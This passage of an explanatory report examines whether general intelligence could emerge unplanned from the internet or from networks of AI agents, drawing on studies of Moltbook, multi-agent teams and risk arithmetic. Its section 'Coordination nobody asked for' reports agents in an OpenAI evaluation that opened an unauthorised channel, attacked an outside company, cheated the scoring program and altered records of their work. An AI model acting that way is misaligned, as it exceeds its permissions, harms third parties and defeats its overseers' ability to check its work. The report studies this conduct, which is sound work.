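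Models trained on complex patterns unexpectedly drew on earlier rows, even though they needed only the present row and an eight-entry table to predict the next one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this more elaborate solution made the models better at other tasks. When the researchers shuffled the rows, which kept each row as complex as before but removed the sequence over time, the models learned the easy puzzles much more slowly.

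They conjecture from these results that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity", but the results are much too weak to show this. The models generally reached near-perfect accuracy on the puzzles whichever rule they had been trained on, so the comparison is only of how fast they learned. On the hard puzzles, complexity accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in that speed (a correlation of 0.39). Most models never passed 20 per cent at Nim. The puzzles were also so simple that solving them is weak evidence of an ability to cope with many kinds of new situation.

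The word "only" also leaves out that every model had a designed architecture, an objective and a learning rule, and that the researchers retrained its outer layers for each task. All the models in the main comparison had the same design, so the complexity was in the material they learned from. The automata were the complex systems in the experiment, and they did not learn to play chess.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tested whether such patterns help with language. They first trained models on 164 million tokens from randomly generated automata and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The automata training reduced perplexity, a measure of error equal to e raised to the power of the loss, by up to about 6 per cent, and helped more than starting with ten times as much web text. Simpler patterns worked better for models later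 trained on code, and more complex ones for those trained on mathematics or web text.

So a model can learn something useful from meaningless patterns. But a 6 per cent fall in perplexity lowers the loss by only about 0.06 nats, compared with nearly 8 in the earlier example of ordinary training. Almost all the improvement over an untrained network still came from data that people had produced.

### The internet as training material

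Much of that data came from the internet. Lee and colleagues used text collections including OpenWebText, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, all gathered from web pages. They trained their largest model on 98 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. The internet was essential to the rise of large AI models because no other source offered so much varied writing in a form that computers could easily copy.

Developers copied pages from the Web, filtered them and used them to train a separate network in a data centre. Training changed that network's connections but left the Web's links and the internet's routing tables as they were, so the internet did not itself become intelligent. A copy of the model on a single group of machines would still work if every website went offline, and deleting the model would leave the Web no less capable than it was before the training. Lee and colleagues describe text as an incomplete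 record of human thought and of the world it describes. The internet stored and delivered that record much as a library would.

Large AI models therefore count against the sufficiency claim, because an untrained network is as large and complex as a trained one but can do almost nothing. They do support a limited likelihood claim. If a network has a suitable design and someone trains it on rich data, greater size makes broad ability more likely, and fairly dependable at the scale of today's best models. Training corresponds to F, the extra feature in the invented example where one complex system in a thousand had what intelligence requires. The models show that the chance of intelligence can be high in systems that have F, but they don't show how often a large network would acquire F without anyone's help, and the probability for the internet depends on that.

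Large AI models strengthen the possibility claim by removing one objection to it. Before they existed, a sceptic could reasonably say that no network of computer chips had ever shown broad ability, and that perhaps none could. Individual models now show such ability, so that objection no longer holds. The models also show that the process that shapes a network doesn't have to aim at general intelligence, since training them to predict the next word was enough to produce abilities nobody had specified. For intelligence to emerge unplanned, some process on the internet would still have to keep adjusting the network as a whole towards a goal at least as demanding as predicting the next word.

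## Does intelligence arise when many AI agents are connected?

In older versions of the idea, the parts of the network were telephones, routers or transistors, so all the intelligence had to come from the connections. Companies now connect AI agents to the internet. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser and often alongside other agents. Because of their training, these agents can already plan, write code and answer difficult questions. As with the global brain, the network adds something only if the agents together can do what the best of them can't do alone.

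Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, express this as an inequality. Let fᵢ(x) be the quality of agent i's answer to problem x when it works alone, and g(x) the quality of the group's answer. The group shows collective intelligence on x if

g(x) > max fᵢ(x),

which means that it beats every member and not only the average one. A million agents that never read each other's messages are just a million separate agents, however good each one is.

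### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes the most detailed case that a network of agents could pass this test. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can do any task people can routinely do. The paper argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general on its own, whereas most safety research assumes that one developer will build it as a single system.

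Their example is producing a financial report. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work. Agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D runs code to find trends in them. Agent A then writes the summary. Together, the four agents can produce a report that none could produce alone.

With enough different agents, the same division of labour might cover nearly everything. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task and each agent can do a random 20 per cent of them. Together, ten agents can do 1 − 0.8^10 of the tasks, or about 89 per cent, and twenty can do almost 99 per cent. But if the twenty agents are copies of one model with the same tools, they can still do only 20 per cent. Copies tend to fail at the same things, though Tomašev and his co-authors see copying as an advantage because copies are less likely to work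 against each other. They expect agents to differ because of their tools and their "scaffolding", the software around a model that directs its steps and often makes it better in one field at the expense of others.

Nobody has to plan the whole patchwork, because each step towards it can be profitable on its own. A business usually wants the cheapest agent that does the job well enough, so developers have a reason to build many specialised ones. Companies also publish shared rules for connecting agents, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, which help agents find tools and pass on tasks. If someone then introduced a better orchestrator, a program that decides which agent gets which task, the network's abilities could rise suddenly. Tomašev and colleagues think this could happen even without a central orchestrator, if agents can look each other up in directories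 and buy each other's services.

The economic argument is weaker if single models keep becoming more general. Once one model can do nearly every task at a reasonable price, there is little reason to build a patchwork of agents for general ability. Tomašev and his co-authors reply that specialised models might still be slightly cheaper. That would keep many agents in use, but the network would only save money on tasks the single model could already do.

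The patchwork might also include people. The DeepMind researchers would still count it as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work while people did only narrow jobs for them. In today's "global brain" of users and computers, by contrast, people set nearly all the goals.

Gharbawi, in *The gathering swarm*, makes a similar argument on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their personal views. He compares specialised agents to ants, which solve problems together by following scent trails that no ant planned, and calls the internet's bots and services a "proto-ecosystem" from which more advanced abilities might emerge. He worries that regulators who test agents one at a time would miss this. One of his examples is AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II at expert level, but DeepMind designed and trained it to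 win that one game. Gharbawi accepts that none of his examples has the agency that general intelligence requires. He answers the objection that separate agents may develop conflicting goals by pointing to human societies, which handle such conflicts through shared norms and institutions. But societies designed many of those institutions, so the comparison gives limited support to the idea that agents would resolve their conflicts spontaneously.

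### How would anyone recognise it?

An examiner can test a single system for general intelligence, but a patchwork of agents might reach it at no clear moment. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form.

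The word "routinely" rules out a lucky success, and the range of subjects rules out a team that can only write financial reports. But a group can beat its members for uninteresting reasons. Agent D can't write the report alone partly because it has no search tool, and one agent with all the tools might do as well as the four together. Groups also get more attempts. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of a thousand such agents solves it is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996 per cent, provided their attempts are independent. A single agent that makes a thousand independent attempts has the same chance, and in both cases something has to pick out the right answer. A fair comparison would therefore give the best member the same tools and computing time as the whole group.

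The DeepMind paper leaves open whether the change would be gradual or sudden. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of one part of the process, how agents divide into roles. In its model, pairs of agents play a game that resembles two drivers meeting at a narrow bridge, where each can go or wait. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both wait, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. If the agents can't tell who should go, the equilibrium is for each to choose at random, and they average 2.5 points. If they can tell from each other's past behaviour who usually goes, they average 4.

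Roles in this model reinforce themselves, because an agent that goes more often becomes easier to recognise as one that goes. They take hold when the product of four quantities exceeds 1: how long an agent's identity lasts, how well agents use what they observe, how clearly they can observe each other, and how strong the conventions are. Each agent has a fixed rate of encounters, so adding agents doesn't push the product over the threshold, whereas Clarke's telephone network woke when it reached a critical size. When there are several conventions, roles can appear one after another or in an avalanche. Puelma Touzel applies the theory to distributed AGI, but so far it is a model with simulations, and learning who should cross a bridge first does not make the agents intelligent.

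### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, with agents posting in communities on particular topics, commenting on each other's posts and voting. People set up the agents, usually with a program called OpenClaw, which wakes each agent at intervals to check the site. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called "Crustafarianism" and inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

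The platform claimed 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled them. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 agents that posted or commented at least once in the first eight months. They analysed 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments and found many of the statistical patterns of human social media. A few posts attract enormous discussions while most get little attention. Commenting also slows as a post ages, much as it does on Twitter, so a ten-hour-old post gains new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post.

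Voting on Moltbook was less like human voting. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. As Moltbook discussions grew, they gained more parallel replies rather than longer chains of replies. In those with at least 25 comments, the longest chain typically had only three levels. Activity also fell after the launch, from a peak of about 124,000 active agents a week to less than a tenth of that.

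Human-like statistics are poor evidence of a collective mind, since earthquakes and solar flares have a timing pattern close to the brain's. It matters more whether the agents affect one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this by representing each post's meaning as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar posts. They divided each agent's posts into blocks of ten, identified the 30 per cent with the most approval and the 30 per cent with the least, and checked whether the next ten moved closer to the popular ones. On average they didn't, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more like it either.

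The same researchers looked for leaders by mapping who replied to whom each day. A few agents stood out each day, but they changed from day to day. When the researchers asked on the site who the influential users were, the answers did not agree, and some referred to users or posts that did not exist.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied the activity of 148,000 agents over the first month and reached a different conclusion. They report that agents respond strongly to approval. Agents, especially popular ones, tended to write more than half of their posts after their most upvoted one. *MoltNet* also reports shared conventions, citing agents' complaints when posts for trading a digital token flooded the site. Of 886 posts discussing the flood, 305 were complaints.

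The two findings about approval are compatible, because an agent could post more after a successful post without learning why it succeeded. The evidence that approval causes extra posting is fairly weak. If an agent's best post came early, when the site was busiest, most of its posts would come afterwards even if it never reacted to votes. Despite their more positive view, Feng and colleagues found very little dialogue. Only 2.9 per cent of the pairs of agents they examined commented on each other's posts, and about two-thirds of posts got no comments.

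### Why so little conversation?

Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, argue that the way the agents are connected limits their collective intelligence. They studied 2.4 million posts and 3.2 million comments from January to March and put the share of posts without replies at 93.5 per cent, far above the MoltNet figure. They also scored how equally members took part in each discussion, with 1 meaning perfect equality. Moltbook scored 0.41, Reddit 0.52, and people talking face to face at a conference 0.69. On Moltbook, a few agents attracted comments from many others that did not interact with one another.

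They then connected agents in fixed patterns, using 22 language models from ten companies, and concluded that the agents' connections, rather than their ability, limit collective behaviour. The experiments don't show this. The equality score was nearly the same for every model, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose the connections. But agents with the same connections behaved very differently depending on the model. Under identical conditions, nearly all the agents adopted a proposed norm on some models, and almost none did on others.

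Simulations that use simple rules in place of language models also complicate the case for group discussion. When 5 per cent of agents held a norm at the start, it spread to about 91 per cent of them if they met in pairs, but to less than 2 per cent if they met in threes. In threes, the norm took over only when about 10 per cent or more of agents began with it.

The agents' instructions may explain more of their behaviour than the connections between them do. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days and found that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads. They then compared the agents' behaviour with archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook added it to the checklist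 they follow on each visit. A new version of the checklist in March halved the number of daily posts.

Much of what looked like spontaneous social life therefore came from a file that somebody at Moltbook wrote. The lack of conversation may not be a fixed limit either, since a different checklist might produce more conversation.

### Who was behind the striking posts?

The agents' owners could also tell them what to write. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate human direction from independent behaviour. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person might prompt it at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. The result is 0 if every gap is four hours, and 1.3 if the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and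 those above 1 as influenced by people.

His data covered 55,932 agents over 14 days, of which 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. By this measure, 15.3 per cent of those were autonomous, 54.8 per cent were influenced by people, and the rest were unclear. He also traced six phenomena that had spread widely outside the site, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, the platform's design prompted one, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

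A security breach that took Moltbook offline for 44 hours provided a check on the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted had irregular timing, well above their usual share. This would be expected if people who were actively directing their agents came back first. Timing is still a rough guide, because an agent that wakes every four hours but only sometimes posts will also leave irregular gaps. Li also found no link between irregular timing and promotional language or other signs of prompting in the text. His percentages are uncertain, but the religion and the manifestos are clearly unreliable evidence that a mind emerged from the network.

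### Can the group solve problems?

The *Superminds Test* examined this question directly on Moltbook. Xirui Li and colleagues created agents that looked like ordinary members, had them post problems with known answers, and observed how the others responded. They used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions in many subjects. They also posted school-level sums with the necessary facts split across comments by different agents, and a counting game in which an agent only had to read the latest number and write the next.

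| Task | Posts | Posts with a reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very difficult questions | 2,158 | 35 | 4 posts received a correct answer |
| Sums with scattered facts | 103 | 10 | 11 of 17 comments were correct |
| Counting | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 comments continued the count correctly |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which many of the agents use, answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent of the difficult questions correctly when working alone. Moltbook's agents answered fewer than 0.2 per cent correctly, mostly because nobody replied. Even on the 35 questions that got replies, the two models answered five and seven correctly and the agents four. The discussion as a whole reached the right answer on only three, so it added nothing to the individual comments.

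The researchers also removed the comments that stated an answer and gave the rest of these discussions to nine models as hints. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. There were only 35 questions, and most of these changes amount to one or two answers, but the results show no sign that the discussions contained a useful shared line of reasoning.

The sums are the most encouraging result. Agents rarely attempted them, but 11 of the 12 comments that gave an answer were right, so agents could combine facts from several others when they tried.

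All this is good evidence against the idea that connecting enough capable agents makes the whole more capable, but much weaker evidence about what connected agents could do if they had a reason to cooperate. Moltbook's agents gained nothing by solving a problem, and their instructions were to take part in a social site. A hard chemistry question posted on a busy human forum might also get no useful reply from people who could solve it in a laboratory.

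### Coordination nobody asked for

Agents with a shared problem have behaved very differently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying it. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined in an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. Greenblatt's own summary of the findings (2026), which has the same title, adds that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole evaluation, and that they then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it.

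Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares this with another incident that began in May, when OpenAI agents doing unrelated web research started to share answers on a nearly abandoned wiki. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names they chose themselves. Simon, who works at Microsoft and has studied how people communicate in disasters, thinks the agents resemble crowds that improvise when their usual channels fail.

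In the July incident, the agents developed conventions for identifying themselves, replying to messages and reserving shared resources. One agent came to direct hundreds of others, though nobody had given it that role. The organisation was fragile. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and some refused to take part. Several agents came up with the same conventions independently, possibly just because they had similar training and instructions. The investigators cautioned that their automated analysis might overstate how much the agents coordinated.

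The group could learn from experiments that shut down the agent running them, which an isolated agent couldn't do. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs and left the results in shared messages for the others. A single agent that restarted with its predecessor's notes would have a similar advantage, however.

Sharing messages also spread a mistake. Many agents acted on the false claim that the scoring program would inspect records of their work for cheating, and some put considerable effort into altering those records. According to Simon, agents had read the claim in a document and then confirmed it to one another without new evidence. Like the crowd that copied its answers from one web page, the agents were no more reliable than their source.

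The agents coordinated spontaneously, since nobody designed them to work as a group. The group is harder to call a new intelligence, because OpenAI had trained each agent to be capable and the evaluation supplied the goal. Much of what the group achieved could have come from many agents working in parallel and sharing what they found. Showing that the group had abilities of its own would require comparing it with a single agent that had the same tools and total computing time.

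The roughly 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident, which had a common task, organised themselves far more than the 185,000 agents on the chat site Moltbook did. They may also have been more capable, so the common task may not explain the whole difference, but the number of agents clearly wasn't the deciding factor.

### Teams against their best member

Controlled experiments can compare a team with its best member, which real incidents don't allow. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that self-organising teams of language models did between 6.3 and 41.1 per cent worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The models tended to compromise when they should have deferred to the expert. For example, if the expert correctly answers 100 and four others answer 60, a team that settles on the average answers 68. The problem got worse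 as teams grew, because more members diluted the expert's view. However, compromising also protected teams from a member that deliberately gave bad advice.

Teams have an advantage when they can divide the work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) concludes that several agents tend to beat one on tasks that split into independent parts, but can do worse when each step depends on the last, because they spend time communicating and make mistakes in coordination. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the limit on the gain in speed. If agents can share out 90 per cent of a job and must do the rest in order, N agents finish it

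1/(0.1 + 0.9/N)

times as fast as one. Ten agents are about 5.3 times as fast, a thousand are 9.9 times as fast, and no number of agents can be more than ten times as fast. The formula leaves out the time they spend communicating, so real teams gain less.

The patchwork hypothesis relies on tasks dividing cleanly and each part going to an agent with the right skill. The experiments with experts suggest that agents have difficulty assigning work to the right specialist without help, since those teams failed to make full use of a specialist they had already identified. A good orchestrator might solve this, but it would most likely come from a company that built it for that purpose. Any general ability that resulted would be spontaneous only if the company had been aiming at something narrower.

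## When does a near-zero chance per year matter?

No experiment with software or AI agents has produced a network that became intelligent without a designer, but none has shown this to be impossible. Someone who accepts all the evidence might still put the internet's chance of becoming intelligent at one in a million a year, a proportion the Open University compares to 30 seconds in a year. Whether a chance that small can be ignored depends on how long the internet lasts, whether the chance changes, what else might happen first, and how much harm a spontaneous intelligence could do.

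### How small chances add up

Let p be the annual chance, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The probability of getting through one year without it is 1 − p. For two years it is (1 − p)², and for n years (1 − p)ⁿ. The cumulative chance, that the event happens at least once in n years, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the annual chance is one in a thousand, the cumulative chance over 100 years is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. Adding up the annual chances gives 10 per cent, which is close. Over a thousand years, adding them up gives 100 per cent, but the true figure is about 63 per cent.

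| Annual chance | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 99.995% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Any annual chance above zero makes it possible for the internet to wake up, but people who say it will do so "eventually" are making a stronger claim. If the annual chance p stays the same and the network lasts for ever, the chance that it hasn't woken up after n years, (1 − p)ⁿ, shrinks towards zero, so waking up becomes almost certain. But at one in a million a year, it takes about 693,000 years to reach an even chance. That is about 140 times as long as people have been writing, and the internet is only decades old.

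The annual chance must also not fall too quickly. Suppose it starts at one in a million and drops by 1 per cent each year, perhaps because security software gets better at removing programs that copy themselves. The annual chances then add up to 10^-6 / 0.01, or one in 10,000, so the event will almost certainly never happen, even if the network lasts for ever.

The geologist Mark Stelten (2024) puts the chance of an eruption at Yellowstone at about 0.001 per cent a year, or one in 100,000. Lava flows erupted there roughly every 20,000 years between 160,000 and 70,000 years ago, and none has erupted since. Stelten says that a volcano is never really "due". If the annual chance is steady, 70,000 quiet years do not make an eruption next year any more likely. The same would be true of intelligence emerging in the internet after fifty years without a sign of it.

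Stelten also explains why it can be wrong to assume a steady chance. Yellowstone's eruptions come in groups, so the true chance may be well above the average in some periods and well below it in others. Every figure in the table depends on the assumption that a network can become intelligent spontaneously, which is less certain than Yellowstone's ability to erupt.

### What if the chance rises?

People who expect intelligence to emerge from the internet usually think that growth makes this more likely. Suppose the chance is one in a million in the first year and doubles every two years, so each year's chance is about 1.41 times the previous year's. The cumulative chance is 1 minus the product of each year's probability that intelligence doesn't emerge.

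| Years | Steady chance of one in a million | Chance that doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.007% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 0.25% |
| 30 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 36 | 0.004% | 49% |
| 40 | 0.004% | 97% |

The cumulative chance reaches one half after about 36 years, instead of 693,000. Most of the rise comes near the end, so twenty years without intelligence emerging would be almost no evidence against this scenario. Starting at one in a billion would delay the halfway point by only 20 years, because ten more doublings would make up nearly all the difference. A slower rise would delay it much more. If the yearly chance started at one in a million but doubled every 20 years, the cumulative chance would take about 290 years to reach one half.

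But the result depends on assuming that the network keeps doubling in size and that the chance grows in proportion. Eighteen doublings in 36 years would multiply the number of devices by about 262,000. Starting from five billion phones and computers, there would be about 160,000 devices for every person alive today. Long before then, growth would have to slow down or come from something other than adding devices.

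There is also little reason to expect the chance to grow in proportion to size. Adding fireflies to the Kuramoto model doesn't synchronise a weakly coupled population, and the OpenAI agents organised themselves far more than Moltbook's much larger population did. If size alone has no effect, the annual chance could stay at or near zero however large the network became.

The chance could also rise faster than the network grows. If it depended on the number of possible pairs of devices, it would roughly quadruple each time the number of devices doubled. If devices doubled every two years, the cumulative chance would then pass one half in less than 20 years. The chance might instead depend on the quality of the software, and jump when someone added a missing part. Nobody has measurements that would favour one of these patterns.

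### Would someone build one first?

Several companies are openly trying to build an AI with general intelligence at or above the human level. Suppose that spontaneous emergence has a steady annual rate p, and deliberate construction of an equally capable system has a steady annual rate r. In any short period, the chance that one of them happens is proportional to p + r, and the spontaneous route's share of that chance is p/(p + r). If neither happens, the next period begins with the same odds. The chance that the spontaneous route comes first is therefore

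p/(p + r).

With p at one in a million and r at 0.05, which means an average wait of 20 years for deliberate construction, this is

0.000001 / 0.050001 ≈ 0.00002,

or 2 in 100,000. The figure for r is only an illustration, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even if deliberate construction had only a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, the spontaneous route would come first about once in a thousand races. For an even chance, the two rates would have to be equal.

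The 63 per cent in the million-year column applies only if nothing interrupts the network. If each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people shut the internet down or replace it with something quite different, and a one-in-a-million chance that intelligence arises spontaneously, the same formula gives only about a 0.1 per cent chance that the intelligence arises first.

A rising p would change the odds. A spontaneous chance that starts at one in a million per year and doubles every two years would reach about 26 per cent per year after 36 years. If deliberate construction keeps a 5 per cent chance each year, the probability that nobody has succeeded by then is 0.95^36, or about 16 per cent, so intelligence would have roughly a one-in-six chance of emerging spontaneously first. But faster computers, more connections between them and better programs would help the engineers too,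 and if p and r rise in proportion, the odds stay the same.

Another argument suggests that deliberate construction will come first. If people know enough to produce intelligence by accident, perhaps while building a program to trade shares or write advertisements, they should know enough to produce it on purpose. Many of them would want to, and people usually achieve something sooner when they are trying to.

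The argument is persuasive for a mind that engineers build in pieces, but it isn't conclusive. A company can profit from a technique before anyone realises how much the technique can do, and language models have already surprised their developers. The argument is also weaker for replicators, because evolution produced human minds without anyone understanding how minds work. If programs on the internet could evolve freely for long enough, their progress wouldn't depend on what engineers understood.

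A spontaneous intelligence could still matter if it appeared on a network where people had already built intelligent systems, because it might have different goals. But it would be much harder to recognise, since anyone who noticed intelligent behaviour on the internet would first suspect one of those systems.

### Which small risks do regulators act on?

How much a small chance matters also depends on what would happen if the event occurred. Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss. If a spontaneous intelligence could do no worse than disrupt trade at a cost of $50 billion, an annual chance of one in a million would give an expected loss of $50,000 a year. Suppose instead that it would have a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss would then be

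0.000001 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 deaths a year.

Neither figure allows for the good that such an intelligence might do, which could be just as large.

Regulators of dangerous industries have to decide which small annual risks are acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out its general approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a one-in-a-million annual risk of death to an individual as very low, and notes that using electricity carries about the same risk. Companies must reduce risks between that level and an upper limit as far as is reasonably practicable. Above the limit, the regulator would normally not allow the activity, whatever its benefits.

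Nuclear regulators set lower figures for accidents that could kill many people. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has a basic level that new plants should at least meet and a much stricter objective. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has debated similar numbers since the 1970s, according to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

| Event | Regulator's figure | Annual chance |
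|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | HSE upper limit | 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a particular member of the public | HSE upper limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Industrial accident that kills 50 or more | HSE upper limit | 1 in 5,000 |
| Radiation accident at a nuclear site that kills 100 or more | ONR basic level | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same accident | ONR objective | 1 in 10 million |
| Large-scale core melt in one reactor | NRC design objective, 1983 | 1 in 10,000 |
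| Large release of radioactive material from one reactor | NRC proposal, 1986 | 1 in a million |

The American figures are less firm than they look. In 1986 the Commission left the core-melt objective out of its final policy and proposed the large-release figure only for further study. NRC (1998) records that its staff had trouble turning that figure into a guideline.

The unit of a probability matters as much as the number. If each of 100 reactors had a one-in-10,000 chance of a core melt every year, the chance of at least one core melt in 40 years would be about 33 per cent. Aviation's target of one in a billion is per hour of flight. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that regulators began with a limit of one fatal accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours, then divided it among about 100 possible failures, giving each a limit of one in a billion. For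 an aircraft that flew all year without landing, one in a billion per hour would be about one in 114,000 per year.

By these standards, a one-in-a-million annual chance of something that could kill hundreds of people is not negligible. It is well within ONR's basic level but ten times its objective. But HSE warns that its own limit for accidents with many deaths applies directly only to major industrial sites, and may not be valid even for a burst dam.

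The limits are hard to apply to an event that could affect everyone. In the example with 80 expected deaths, each person's own risk is only one in 100 million a year, a hundredth of the level that HSE considers very low, so a regulator who looked only at individual risk would see no problem. If we lower HSE's limit for 50 deaths in proportion to the number killed, an accident that killed eight billion people would have to be rarer than one in 800 billion a year. No one could show that any technology met such a limit. HSE believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", but a rule that ignored likelihood would prohibit anything that could conceivably cause a disaster.

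A more useful approach is to compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety tentatively proposed spending up to $5 million to prevent each early death. If a monitoring scheme halved the risk in the example, preventing 40 expected deaths a year, it would be worth up to $200 million a year by that standard. If the annual chance were one in a trillion, it would be worth up to $200 a year. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the annual chance, which nobody has measured.

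### Pascal's mugger

Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous outcomes can also lead to absurd decisions. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and has to persuade the philosopher Blaise Pascal to give up his wallet. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has the powers and will keep his promise. The expected gain is

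10^18 / 10^16 − 1 = 99 happy days,

so Pascal, who always chooses the option with the highest expected value, hands over the wallet.

Almost everyone thinks he should have kept it. The problem's name comes from *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 post by Yudkowsky, the critic of "emergence", which explains why doubting larger promises more may not help. Some theories of reasoning give a claim a lower probability the longer its shortest description is, but a very short description can specify an enormous number. In computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of powers with 7.6 trillion threes in it. Under those theories, adding one symbol hardly lowers the probability, but it makes the reward too large to write out.

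For the internet, the objection is that a person could justify almost any expense by claiming that an intelligence might emerge there spontaneously and destroy a vast future. If the chance is one in a trillion, the person can imagine a future with a trillion times as many people, and the expected loss is large again.

One reply to Pascal's mugging is to ignore every probability below some threshold, but this fails when small risks accumulate. If we ignored every risk of one in a million or less, we could ignore a million independent risks that together had a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. We could also make almost any danger fall below the threshold by dividing it into shorter periods. A one-in-a-thousand chance per year is only about one in nine million per hour.

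The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty" instead. If a person claims that your choice will decide the fate of a trillion others, you should doubt it partly because very few people can be in such a position. The probability then falls as the number of people affected rises, which cancels the larger reward. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* notes Yudkowsky's objection that the penalty could make us dismiss such claims even when there is enough evidence to take them seriously. For example, it could make us dismiss an engineer who has discovered a real fault in a system that everyone depends on, because few people are ever in that position either.

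Another reply is that the mugger's story is only one of many remote possibilities. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that the offer should also make Pascal consider others, such as that the mugger is an evil tempter who will punish anyone who accepts. Similarly, a programme to stop the internet from becoming intelligent might prevent a great disaster, but it might also prevent a great benefit or cause a different harm. If we have no evidence about which is more likely, the enormous stakes on each side give us no reason to act. This reply fails once we have even modest evidence that one outcome is more likely than its opposite.

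The problem also arises without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a drink and argues from plausible claims about humanity's long-term future. Everyday actions have a tiny chance of affecting that future, and so many people may live in it that even a tiny chance seems to matter.

Tiny probabilities can differ greatly in size, however. Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is ten billion times smaller than one in a million, and people sensibly take precautions against risks of one in a million. Regulators also have better reasons for their figures. Engineers know how a reactor can melt, and they can estimate the chance partly from how often pumps and valves fail, whereas Pascal picked his number because the mugger wouldn't let him say zero. If the only reason for giving the internet a one-in-a-million chance is that zero seems overconfident, the estimate is no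 better founded than Pascal's, and neither is an expected death toll calculated by multiplying it by eight billion lives.

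## How could anyone estimate the chance?

Nobody has seen a network become intelligent on its own, so the chance can't be estimated by counting past cases, the way it can for pump failures in a reactor. An estimate has to come from experts' guesses, from how long the internet has run without a known case, or from a comparison with something else.

### What experts have said

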